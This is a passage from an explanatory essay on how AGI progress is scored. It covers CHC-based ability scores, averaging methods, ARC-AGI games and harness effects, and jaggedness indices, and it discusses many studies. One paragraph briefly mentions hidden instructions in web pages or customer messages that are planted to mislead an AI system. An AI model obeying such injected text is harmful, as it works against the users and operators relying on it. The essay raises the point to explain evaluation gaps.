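| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
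| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a sequence of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hold a list of numbers in mind and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what you discussed with someone yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
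| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, react or move a mouse pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The tasks are descriptions and examples rather than a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train a model on the answers, and Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to reword questions in case a model has seen them before. They accept that this method can lead two graders to different totals. An earlier version of their own scores for GPT-5 totaled 58.

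In the essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who also co-authored the paper, and Laura Hiscott explain where GPT-5 lost points. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 43.8% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and an average of 88.9% for people. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can judge if the events in a video are physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. GPT-5 also made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix these weaknesses, but think memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024.

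Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. But there are no published scores to check the forecast against. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Newer models would probably earn some of the points GPT-5 missed. All three reasoning points it missed were for working out hidden rules, which is much of what the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles require, and GPT-6 Astra did far better on those puzzles than any earlier model. But Astra still forgets what it has learned when a session ends, so it would probably miss points for memory storage and score 90 or below in total.

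The score with a human scale covers two models for now, but the research group Epoch AI keeps a current index of many models. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on it, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5. The index has no human reference point, so it shows that models have improved but not how they compare with people.

### What happens to a zero in an average

GPT-5's ten scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. Their plain mean is 5.7 out of 10, or 57%. A plain mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Other kinds of average are less forgiving. The power mean has an adjustable exponent *p*:

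M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, the power mean is the plain mean, and as *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. When *p* is 0.5, the square roots of GPT-5's ten scores add up to about 22.15, so they average 2.215, and squaring that gives 4.9 out of 10, or 49%. As *p* approaches 0, the power mean becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. One of the scores is 0, so the geometric mean is also 0. Taking the minimum, on the theory that a system is only as good as its weakest ability, gives 0 as well.

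The same test results therefore put GPT-5 57%, 49% or 0% of the way to AGI, depending on which average is used. Each ability has a maximum score of 10, so a system can average 100% by any of these methods only if it has full marks in everything. The choice of average affects how close a system appears to be to AGI, which is what most people want the number for, but not whether it counts as AGI under this definition.

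In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and so averages the power mean over all values of the exponent *p* between −1 and 1 rather than choosing a single one. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%.

A zero is also a problem here, because it would wipe out the whole lower half of the range. Fourati replaces it with one millionth of full marks, which he describes as a minimum detectable level of ability. With that floor, the geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16%, based on the earlier scores, which total 58. But no test of memory could distinguish a millionth of full marks from 1%, and raising the floor to 1% increases the geometric mean to about 39% and the final score from 24% to about 36%.

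Fourati also simulates a version of GPT-5 whose memory storage scores 30% and whose other scores stay the same. The plain mean rises by 3 points, while Fourati's measure rises from 24% to about 55%, a bigger gain than the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This could be right if the lack of memory holds back everything else, but the formula assumes that it does, so it can't provide evidence for it.

As outside evidence for the 24% figure, Fourati notes that it is close to GPT-5's scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from 10% to 18% depending on the version. The similarity now looks like a coincidence. A model with full marks in nine groups and zero for memory storage would score about 38% on Fourati's measure. But Astra, which still forgets, scored 62.7% on the later ARC-AGI-3, even with the test makers' own harness.

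Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses depends on the work. When Fourati applies the same strict averaging inside each group of abilities, GPT-5's auditory processing score drops from 60% to about 1%, because it scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. The zero for rhythm would not matter to a company that needs recordings transcribed, but weak memory would matter a great deal to one that needs someone to remember its clients. A general score has to use a single exponent to set how strict the averaging is, and no single exponent suits both companies.

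### Google DeepMind's profile

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of averaging across abilities by not publishing a total score. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting a habitual response). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

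Evaluators would keep the tasks for each faculty private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent organisation would audit the tasks and results. The evaluators would then give the same tasks and instructions to the human sample, adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The resulting profile might show a system ahead of 95% of people in reasoning but only 10% in learning.

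Comparing an AI with this sample gives quite different results from comparing it with the skilled adults in *Levels of AGI*. For example, most people who finished school can't program, so an AI that wrote code as well as the median programmer would be at the 50th percentile in *Levels of AGI* but near the top of Google DeepMind's sample. Both percentiles are valid, but a reader who sees only "percentile" can't tell which comparison group was used.

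Percentiles also lose information at both ends. Once a system beats everyone in the sample, further improvement doesn't show, and a system that improves from hopeless to almost as good as the weakest participant stays at zero. Percentiles can exaggerate small differences too. If almost everyone in the sample recognises 99% of a set of everyday objects, a system that recognises 97% would rank near the bottom.

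Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their points to speed. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties. They think it matters, since a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time, but they would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 3 out of 10 points for speed, so dropping speed and averaging the other nine categories would raise its score from 57% to 60%.

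Burnell and colleagues concluded that existing benchmarks weren't good enough to build these profiles, so in March 2026 Google DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions. It asked the public to design tests for the five faculties where the gaps were largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, half for the two best entries on each faculty and half for the four best overall.

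Entrants had a month. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), by an entrant who submitted an "optimizer benchmark" for executive functions, explains that the competition grew out of a worry that current benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or recognised an old one. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is by a member of a two-person team that entered one test of metacognition and one of executive functions, and won a prize for the second. Games are well suited to separating reasoning from recall because a designer can invent rules that do not appear in any model's training data.

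The contest produced tests, which are only part of the protocol. Entrants could try them on leading models, but a model's score on a new game means little until a representative sample of adults has played it, and testing people is slower and more expensive than testing models. Publishing a game also makes it less useful, because developers can then train on it.

### Whether the test measures the same thing in a machine

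An employer can learn something about a person's reasoning from a vocabulary test, because people who know many words tend to reason well. The test measures reasoning only indirectly, through a correlation that psychologists found by testing people. Researchers can't assume that the correlation holds for a language model, which may know every word in the dictionary because its training text included a dictionary. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers would have to check whether human tests were suitable for machines before using them. Aguilera Briones makes the same point about the score of Hendrycks and colleagues. Decades of research on people can't show that an adapted question measures the same property in a machine, or that one scale works for two machines with different designs.

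Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They test dozens of narrow abilities directly instead of inferring them from a few, so they rely less on correlations between abilities. They also cite research finding that many AI capabilities rise together with the amount of computing used in training, which looks a little like *g*. But abilities don't always rise together. In their own table, the mathematics score went from 4 to 10 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't change.

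Khoja and Hiscott describe a test that measures one thing in people and another in a model. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic reasoning test, people look at a grid of shapes and work out which shape is missing. Language models do worse on it than most people, but when researchers describe the same puzzles in words, the top models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott also mention an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic and saw the models' results fall sharply. People see the pictures effortlessly, so the puzzles test their reasoning, but the models' scores depended largely on how well they could make out the pictures.

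A single weakness can then lower a model's score in several of the ten groups. GPT-5 lost 6 points in visual processing, 3 in the visual part of working memory, and 2 in working out rules, a loss Khoja and Hiscott attribute mostly to perception. Those 11 points are about a quarter of the 43 it was missing. For GPT-5, several groups therefore partly measured how well it handled images.

Consistency is also a problem. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports the concern that small changes to a prompt can produce inconsistent answers, which undermines a basic assumption of psychological testing. Burnell and colleagues note that a model's results on the same task can vary widely between attempts, especially when the task has many steps, so they would report the uncertainty around every score. Hendrycks and colleagues give 27% and 57% as single figures. The gap between those two is too large to be noise,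 but a gap of three or four points between two rival models might be noise.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that human-style scores will barely correlate with what language models can do, and that the mismatch will be worst for the most capable models. This goes much further than the examples do. The Raven test was still useful because its result led researchers to look at vision, but they needed to give the puzzles in two forms to find out which ability had failed.

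### Whether tools count

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much it matters whether testers judge the model alone or the whole system. According to Forrester, the harness, the software around the model, raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% by improving its memory, without any change to the model.

It is also hard to say what counts as a tool. Even with the test makers' harness, Astra wrote its own Python libraries in the middle of a game to help it play. Writing them is plausibly a sign of intelligence rather than cheating, like drawing a map of a maze. Long inputs are also hard to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues call them a workaround when they substitute for long-term memory, but GPT-5 earned a point for reading long documents, which requires the same ability to take in a lot of text at once.

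Morris and colleagues suggest deciding case by case which tools to allow, depending on the purpose of the comparison. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person driving a modern car that has automatic safety features, because that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, a test of whether an AI can replace an accountant should give both of them spreadsheets and notes, while a test of whether the model itself can remember should take the notes away. A single general score can't measure both, so it would be better to publish one score with tools and one without.

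### Who chooses the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every group 10 points to reward breadth, and they say other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would get 44% if memory storage counted for 30% of the score and the other nine groups shared the rest equally. It would get 74% if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven groups shared the remaining 40%. People who think memory is the main thing missing from AI could defend the first weighting, and people who mostly use AI for office work could defend the second.

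Some of the weights within the groups are hard to defend. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. The sample question for planning asks for a 14-day route through three European cities that fits some flights and a meeting with a friend, and GPT-5 got the point. Todd's main complaint about the systems of early 2026 was that they couldn't manage projects lasting more than a few days, but a grader using this score would have recorded no weakness in planning.

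Aguilera Briones distinguishes Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed with no stake in AI, from its later use in scoring AI. The people who adapted the tests for AI, set the weights and certify the results made their own choices, which Aguilera Briones wants them to disclose. Disclosure would let readers recalculate the score, though it wouldn't show which weights are right. Hendrycks and colleagues largely meet this standard because they publish every sub-score.

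### Whether the score predicts useful work

Researchers could set the weights less arbitrarily by scoring, say, thirty AI systems on the ten groups and giving each system the same few hundred real jobs, from bookkeeping to handling customer complaints. They could then give more weight to the abilities that best predicted success. Two scored models are too few for this. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests can't replace testing a system on the actual work before using it. They see cognitive tests as a way to explain why a system failed.

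A high score can also overstate what people will get from a system. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as an Expert narrow AI because it made better pictures than most people could draw. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, since many users couldn't write prompts that got the best out of it, and skilled users had begun selling prompts to others. A laboratory that tests a model with carefully written prompts won't see the worse results that many users get.

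The profile of scores has been more informative than the total, though there is little evidence so far. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues identified memory storage as perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. Eleven months later Astra still lacked it, despite large gains in mathematics, coding and puzzle solving. Anyone planning to use AI for work that depends on knowing a client or a project would have learned more from the score of 0 for memory storage than from the total of 57%.

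## Scoring AI by how well it learns new tasks

A developer can train a system on any published list of abilities, so a high score may reflect practice more than intelligence. Some researchers therefore define intelligence as the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. The best-known attempts to score AI this way are a formula from 2007 and a series of puzzles that began in 2019.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

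Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent by adding up its expected reward V, which runs from 0 to 1, in every environment a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. The formula weights each environment's reward by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight.

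Suppose only three environments exist, each a game with two buttons, and on each turn one button gives a reward. One agent always presses left. Another looks for a pattern and misses a few rewards while working it out.

| Game | Which button pays | K | Weight | Reward for always pressing left | Reward for seeking a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always left | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
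| B | Left and right in turn | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | Left twice, right twice, and so on | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Each agent's score is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by its weight. The agent that always presses left scores 0.32 and the pattern-seeker scores 0.35. The scores are close because game A, where pressing left is perfect, has the largest weight. The weights have to shrink somehow because there are infinitely many environments, and the total would otherwise have no limit.

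K also makes the full score impossible to compute. To confirm that no program shorter than six bits produces game C, someone would have to run every shorter program and check its output. That is easy for six bits, but some longer programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones do. A researcher who finds a short program for an environment therefore has an upper limit on K but usually can't show that no shorter program exists.

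The value of K depends on the programming language, too. In a language with no short way to write "take turns", game B might need 5 bits instead of 3. Its weight would fall to 1/32, and the scores would become 0.273 for always pressing left and 0.266 for seeking a pattern, reversing the ranking even though neither agent has changed. A program in one language can run in another with a translator, so the two values of K never differ by more than the translator's length. But a translator may be hundreds of bits long, much longer than the short programs that dominate the score.

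Even with a computable version, an agent whose designer had built in all three patterns would score 0.39, the maximum, without learning anything. No designer could anticipate every possible environment, but any test that people can run includes only a limited number of them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which the AGI Society lists among proposed tests of general intelligence, uses a program to generate interactive environments, which at least makes them harder to prepare for.

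### Skill per unit of experience

Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the skill a system gains per unit of prior knowledge and experience. If two systems learn to play a new card game equally well, but one needs 50 hands and the other five million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. It would be rated less intelligent if its makers had already trained it on a very similar game.

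Nobody can look inside a trained model and add up what it already knows, so Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use tasks that need only "core knowledge", which nearly everyone has. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the latest test in the series, lists what this includes: objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The designers avoid letters, numbers and even the convention that green means go. A model may know far more than a person, but the extra knowledge shouldn't help on these tasks.

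### Each test fell faster

ARC-AGI-1 consists of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but needs more steps of reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games.

| Test | Introduced | Typical time for a person | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
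| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 30 seconds a task | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | Over 75% (OpenAI's o3-preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes a task | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 91.25% (competition winner, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 20 minutes a game | Below 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra with an adapter, September 2026) |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. AI took about five years to pass 75% on that test, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Models trained only to predict text did badly however large they were, and scores rose when models began to reason at length before answering. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model scored 37.6% in December 2025, according to ARC Prize. A year later,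 four teams passed 85% in a competition that requires systems to run offline, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on ARC puzzles or similar ones. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the number codes for colours in ARC files, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* leaves open whether anyone did this on purpose. The colour codes show that the model had been exposed to ARC data, which has been public for years, but not how much that helped.

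Chollet's definition would mark a system down for that practice. The grid tests couldn't, because they recorded only whether the answer was right.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. *Schema* (2026), a paper on AI agents that explore unknown environments, reports that 25 are public, 55 are for the organisers' own evaluations, and 55 are for competitions. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers ran random players for up to a million steps to check that a player could not get past the tutorial by luck.

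ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* bases the score on the number of moves, which the test uses as a stand-in for experience. For each level, the organisers divide a human baseline number of moves by the AI's number and square the result, so an AI that needs twice as many moves gets a quarter of the credit. Using fewer moves than the baseline earns up to 15% extra on a level, though a game can't score above 100%. Level 6 counts six times as much as level 1.

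For example, an AI that matches the human baseline on the first five levels of a six-level game but fails the last one scores 15/21, or 71%. If it takes twice as many moves on each of those five levels, it scores 18%. An AI that clears only the tutorial, at twice the human number of moves, scores about 1%. So the leading models' scores at launch, all below 1%, don't mean that they could do nothing.

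The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 is stricter than it looks. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco, seeing each game once. On the 25 public games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and only 2 of 14 finished the game bp35. The baseline for each level is the median among the people who completed it, so on the hardest levels it reflects the better players. OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

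A perfect score is therefore well above what a typical person would get. Astra, using the adapter, needed about half as many moves per level as the baseline. This surprised the test's makers, who had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even when it won. They now find that once a leading model has learned a game, it usually needs about as many moves as a person.

### One model, two scores

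ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the private games in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9% on the same games in a harness called the Provider Adapter.

The difference is what the model keeps between moves. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its private reasoning and condenses the record of a long game. OpenAI had criticized the standard set-up in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game afresh on every move, and the harness dropped the oldest part of the record as it grew. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

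A good enough harness can do the thinking for the model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a hand-made harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the intelligence there came from the builders. But OpenAI's two settings contain no knowledge of the games, and any paying developer can turn them on. Chollet makes the same distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark and accepts general settings if the company reports them and their cost.

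TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes further, arguing that an assembled system earned the 99.9% while the product on sale is a model. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so keeping a good record of the game probably matters at least as much as preserving reasoning. Still, the adapter contained no information about the games, so Astra must have been able to work out the rules itself. In the standard harness, it often lost what it had worked out.

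The adapter condition is fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. They had no notepad, but people can remember the last ten minutes without one.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, although it isn't neutral. In ARC Prize's December results, as Faisal reports them, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. With adapters they scored 100% and 97.5%. Much of the 20-point gap in the standard harness therefore seems to reflect how well each model writes notes to itself, which is a real skill but not the one the test was designed to measure. Comparing scores across the two conditions is worse. TNW admits that it and others compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness,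 still a large gain in two months.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run code and write its own tools for each game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that result as the performance of the model and its software together.

### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize had warned when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus made a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on the day of the release. He was impressed that the model built explicit descriptions of how each game worked, but thought the key question was how robust that ability would be on open-ended tasks.

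The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and 135 games are a small sample of those skills. If a model fails at something that ordinary people learn in 20 minutes, it isn't AGI by that definition, but success only removes one reason for doubt. This position can look like moving the goalposts, because the foundation had also written that AGI arrives when a system matches the learning efficiency of humans, and Astra has now done so on the foundation's own measure. It also means that no single ARC test could establish that a system is AGI. The foundation would have to keep trying to invent tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI until it couldn't find any more.

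Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, may depart from that pattern. Faisal reports that it is planned for early 2027 and will test the ability to invent new ideas. Many people would struggle with that too, and a test that most people fail can't measure how far AI falls short of them.

Counting moves also ignores the cost of computation. A model could think for hours between moves without losing points. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried. Ignoring computation fits Chollet's definition, which concerns experience, but an employer would want to know how much of both a model needs.

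The biggest gap is that the games don't test whether learning lasts. People can finish most of them in a few minutes, and ARC Prize closes a scoring session after 24 hours at most. A system could score 100% and remember none of it the next day, which is roughly Astra's position. The games also don't test whether skills build on one another, because the designers wanted every game to be new. To check this, they compared the length of one program that solves two games with the combined length of two separate programs. If the shared program was less than half as long, the games were probably too alike. Keeping the games different prevents a model from relying on earlier ones, but it also means that a player who remembered them all would gain little.

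Most skilled work depends on building on what one has learned over time. Legg and Hutter's formula covers this in principle, since it includes environments that reward an agent for what it learned long before. A practical test might give an AI and some newly hired people the same unfamiliar job for six weeks, then compare how much each improved. The test would be slow, and the organisers would need a new job for every round.

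## How uneven AI abilities are, and whether they are evening out

GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical player, but it doesn't retain what it learned after the session ends. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. People are uneven too, but we know roughly which abilities go together in a person, so we expect a machine that can do a hard task to be able to do any task we find easier.

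Whether the unevenness lasts will help decide how long AI takes to get from meeting the loosest definitions of AGI to meeting the strictest.

### From Moravec's paradox to the consultants

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers needed relatively little computation to reason well but a great deal to see and move. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years but had only recently produced abstract thought. We find seeing easy because the brain does the work without our noticing.

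Language models turned out to be uneven at desk work as well. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-3, which could do complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which people expect computers to do well.

The word "jagged" caught on through an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The study came out as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Every consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

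About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that the researchers had judged that GPT-4 could do, all connected with developing and launching a new shoe. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated the quality of their work more than 40% higher. Consultants who scored below average on the baseline task improved by 43%, compared with 17% for those who scored above average.

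The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The figures looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI gave the right advice. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

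This result is worse than a finding that GPT-4 couldn't solve the case, because the consultants with AI were free to ignore it. They didn't recognise that they had moved from tasks it did well to one it did badly. But the researchers used only one case, which they chose because they expected GPT-4 to fail it. The experiment shows that ordinary professional work includes tasks where AI's weakness is hard to spot, though it doesn't measure how common they are. A model from late 2026 might well solve the same case.

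### An index of jaggedness

Measuring how uneven a model is takes many tasks and a human baseline for each. Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed a method in January 2026. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

z = (x − μ) / σ

If human scores follow the normal distribution, a z of 1 puts the model ahead of about 84% of people. They then clip the results, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without clipping, a task at which computers are vastly better than people, such as multiplication, would swamp all the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

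J = √( Σ (z − z̄)² / N )

J is 0 when a model is equally far above or below people at every task, and it can't exceed 3. The worked example compares two of Google's models on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
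| Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82), so by this measure the newer model's abilities are more even.

Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method, and two tasks prove very little. Part of the fall was also inevitable, because both tests have maximum scores and any model that keeps improving on them will end up at the same index, here 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro was close to full marks in mathematics, with only 0.21 left to gain, compared with 1.10 in visual reasoning. ARC Prize found evidence that a Gemini 3 model had been exposed to ARC data, which is another reason not to read much into the gain in visual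 reasoning.

The choice of human baseline matters just as much. The mathematics average comes from teenagers who qualified for a hard competition, while the puzzle average comes from a much less select group. Most adults could solve few AIME problems, so both Gemini models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if compared with ordinary adults. Their indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26.

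Clipping can make a very strong model look perfectly even when it isn't. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above people in law and 40 above them in arithmetic. Clipping reduces both scores to 3, so the index is 0. This is misleading for anyone who wants to know whether AI improves at the same rate everywhere, but it does no harm if the question is whether AI still falls short of people at anything, because this model doesn't.

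A model's lowest scores are more useful than its index for judging progress towards AGI, because a model can become smoother by getting worse. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been only average in mathematics, its index would have been 0.51, better than Gemini 3 Pro's. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both measures. They think of AGI as a floor under all of a system's abilities, with spikes rising above it, and they think the spikes could transform parts of society long before the floor reaches the human level.

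Measures of how uneven AI abilities are leave open which tasks to include. A list of ten or twenty cognitive abilities is short enough to publish with every model, but it can hide a serious weakness inside a broad category. The European Commission's database of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries, too many for anyone to test or take in. Records of what people actually use AI for are more relevant to its effects, but they change as AI changes and describe only past use.

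### Why abilities are uneven

Developers can train a model hardest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model tries a problem many times, a program grades each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works well for mathematics and code. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner contrasts such tasks with planning a child's summer camps. The parent has to compare dates, reviews and where the child's friends are going, which isn't intellectually hard, but no program can grade the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* finds that progress sped up at about the time of the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

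A programmer can paste a code base into a model's prompt, but some work also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. A colleague of Toner's who manages research grants at Georgetown University has to know which of several clumsy websites to use, which guidance is out of date and whom to phone for an exception. An AI could learn this as a new employee does, by doing the job for a few months, but only if it remembered what it learned. This cause of unevenness is therefore partly AI's familiar lack of lasting memory.

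Other people can deliberately make a task harder for AI. A scientist using AI to analyse data has no opponent, but an AI that answers customers or reads web pages may encounter hidden instructions meant to mislead it, and an army's opponents have strong reasons to try the same thing. The same model can therefore be dependable in a laboratory and unsafe on the open web. Ordinary benchmarks don't show this difference because they don't include attacks on the model.

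Physical work is the oldest gap in AI abilities, and Toner argues that it also affects jobs people regard as purely mental. Robots can already mix powders and measure the results, so some materials research is easy to automate. But her husband, a chemist, builds his own parts, works out why they don't quite fit and has taped a takeaway container to his apparatus. An experienced colleague could advise him remotely by video call, but the advice would draw on 40 or 50 years of handling equipment.

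In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) think that models' training data makes them weak at monitoring their own work, changing strategy, learning over a lifetime and understanding other people's feelings. Most of that data consists of what people wrote, and it rarely records how they noticed that they were going wrong or decided to try something else. The researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames that a player can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code for a board with movable pieces, but most often they chose impossible positions. The program already included a chess library that could have caught the mistake.

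Mineault and colleagues propose training AI on recordings of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken commentary and brain activity. Small studies have found some benefit from brain data. But the chess example doesn't show that AI needs such recordings, because a developer could instead reward a model for producing valid chess positions. Recordings of human thought would matter more for abilities that a program can't score, such as understanding how a colleague feels.

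A small experiment supports the broader idea that models learn what their training rewards and little else. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained tiny neural networks to predict the next step in an artificial game. On each turn the network received figures that added up to five totals, but only one total affected the prediction. After training, a simple test could read that total from the network's internal state 97–98% of the time, and the other four only 5–10% of the time. Large language models train on far more varied material, so their gaps may be smaller, but Tsiokos leaves that question open. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) similarly argues, using mathematics, that the more a developer concentrates training on a few capabilities, the more unequal the gains.

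### Why a good average can mislead

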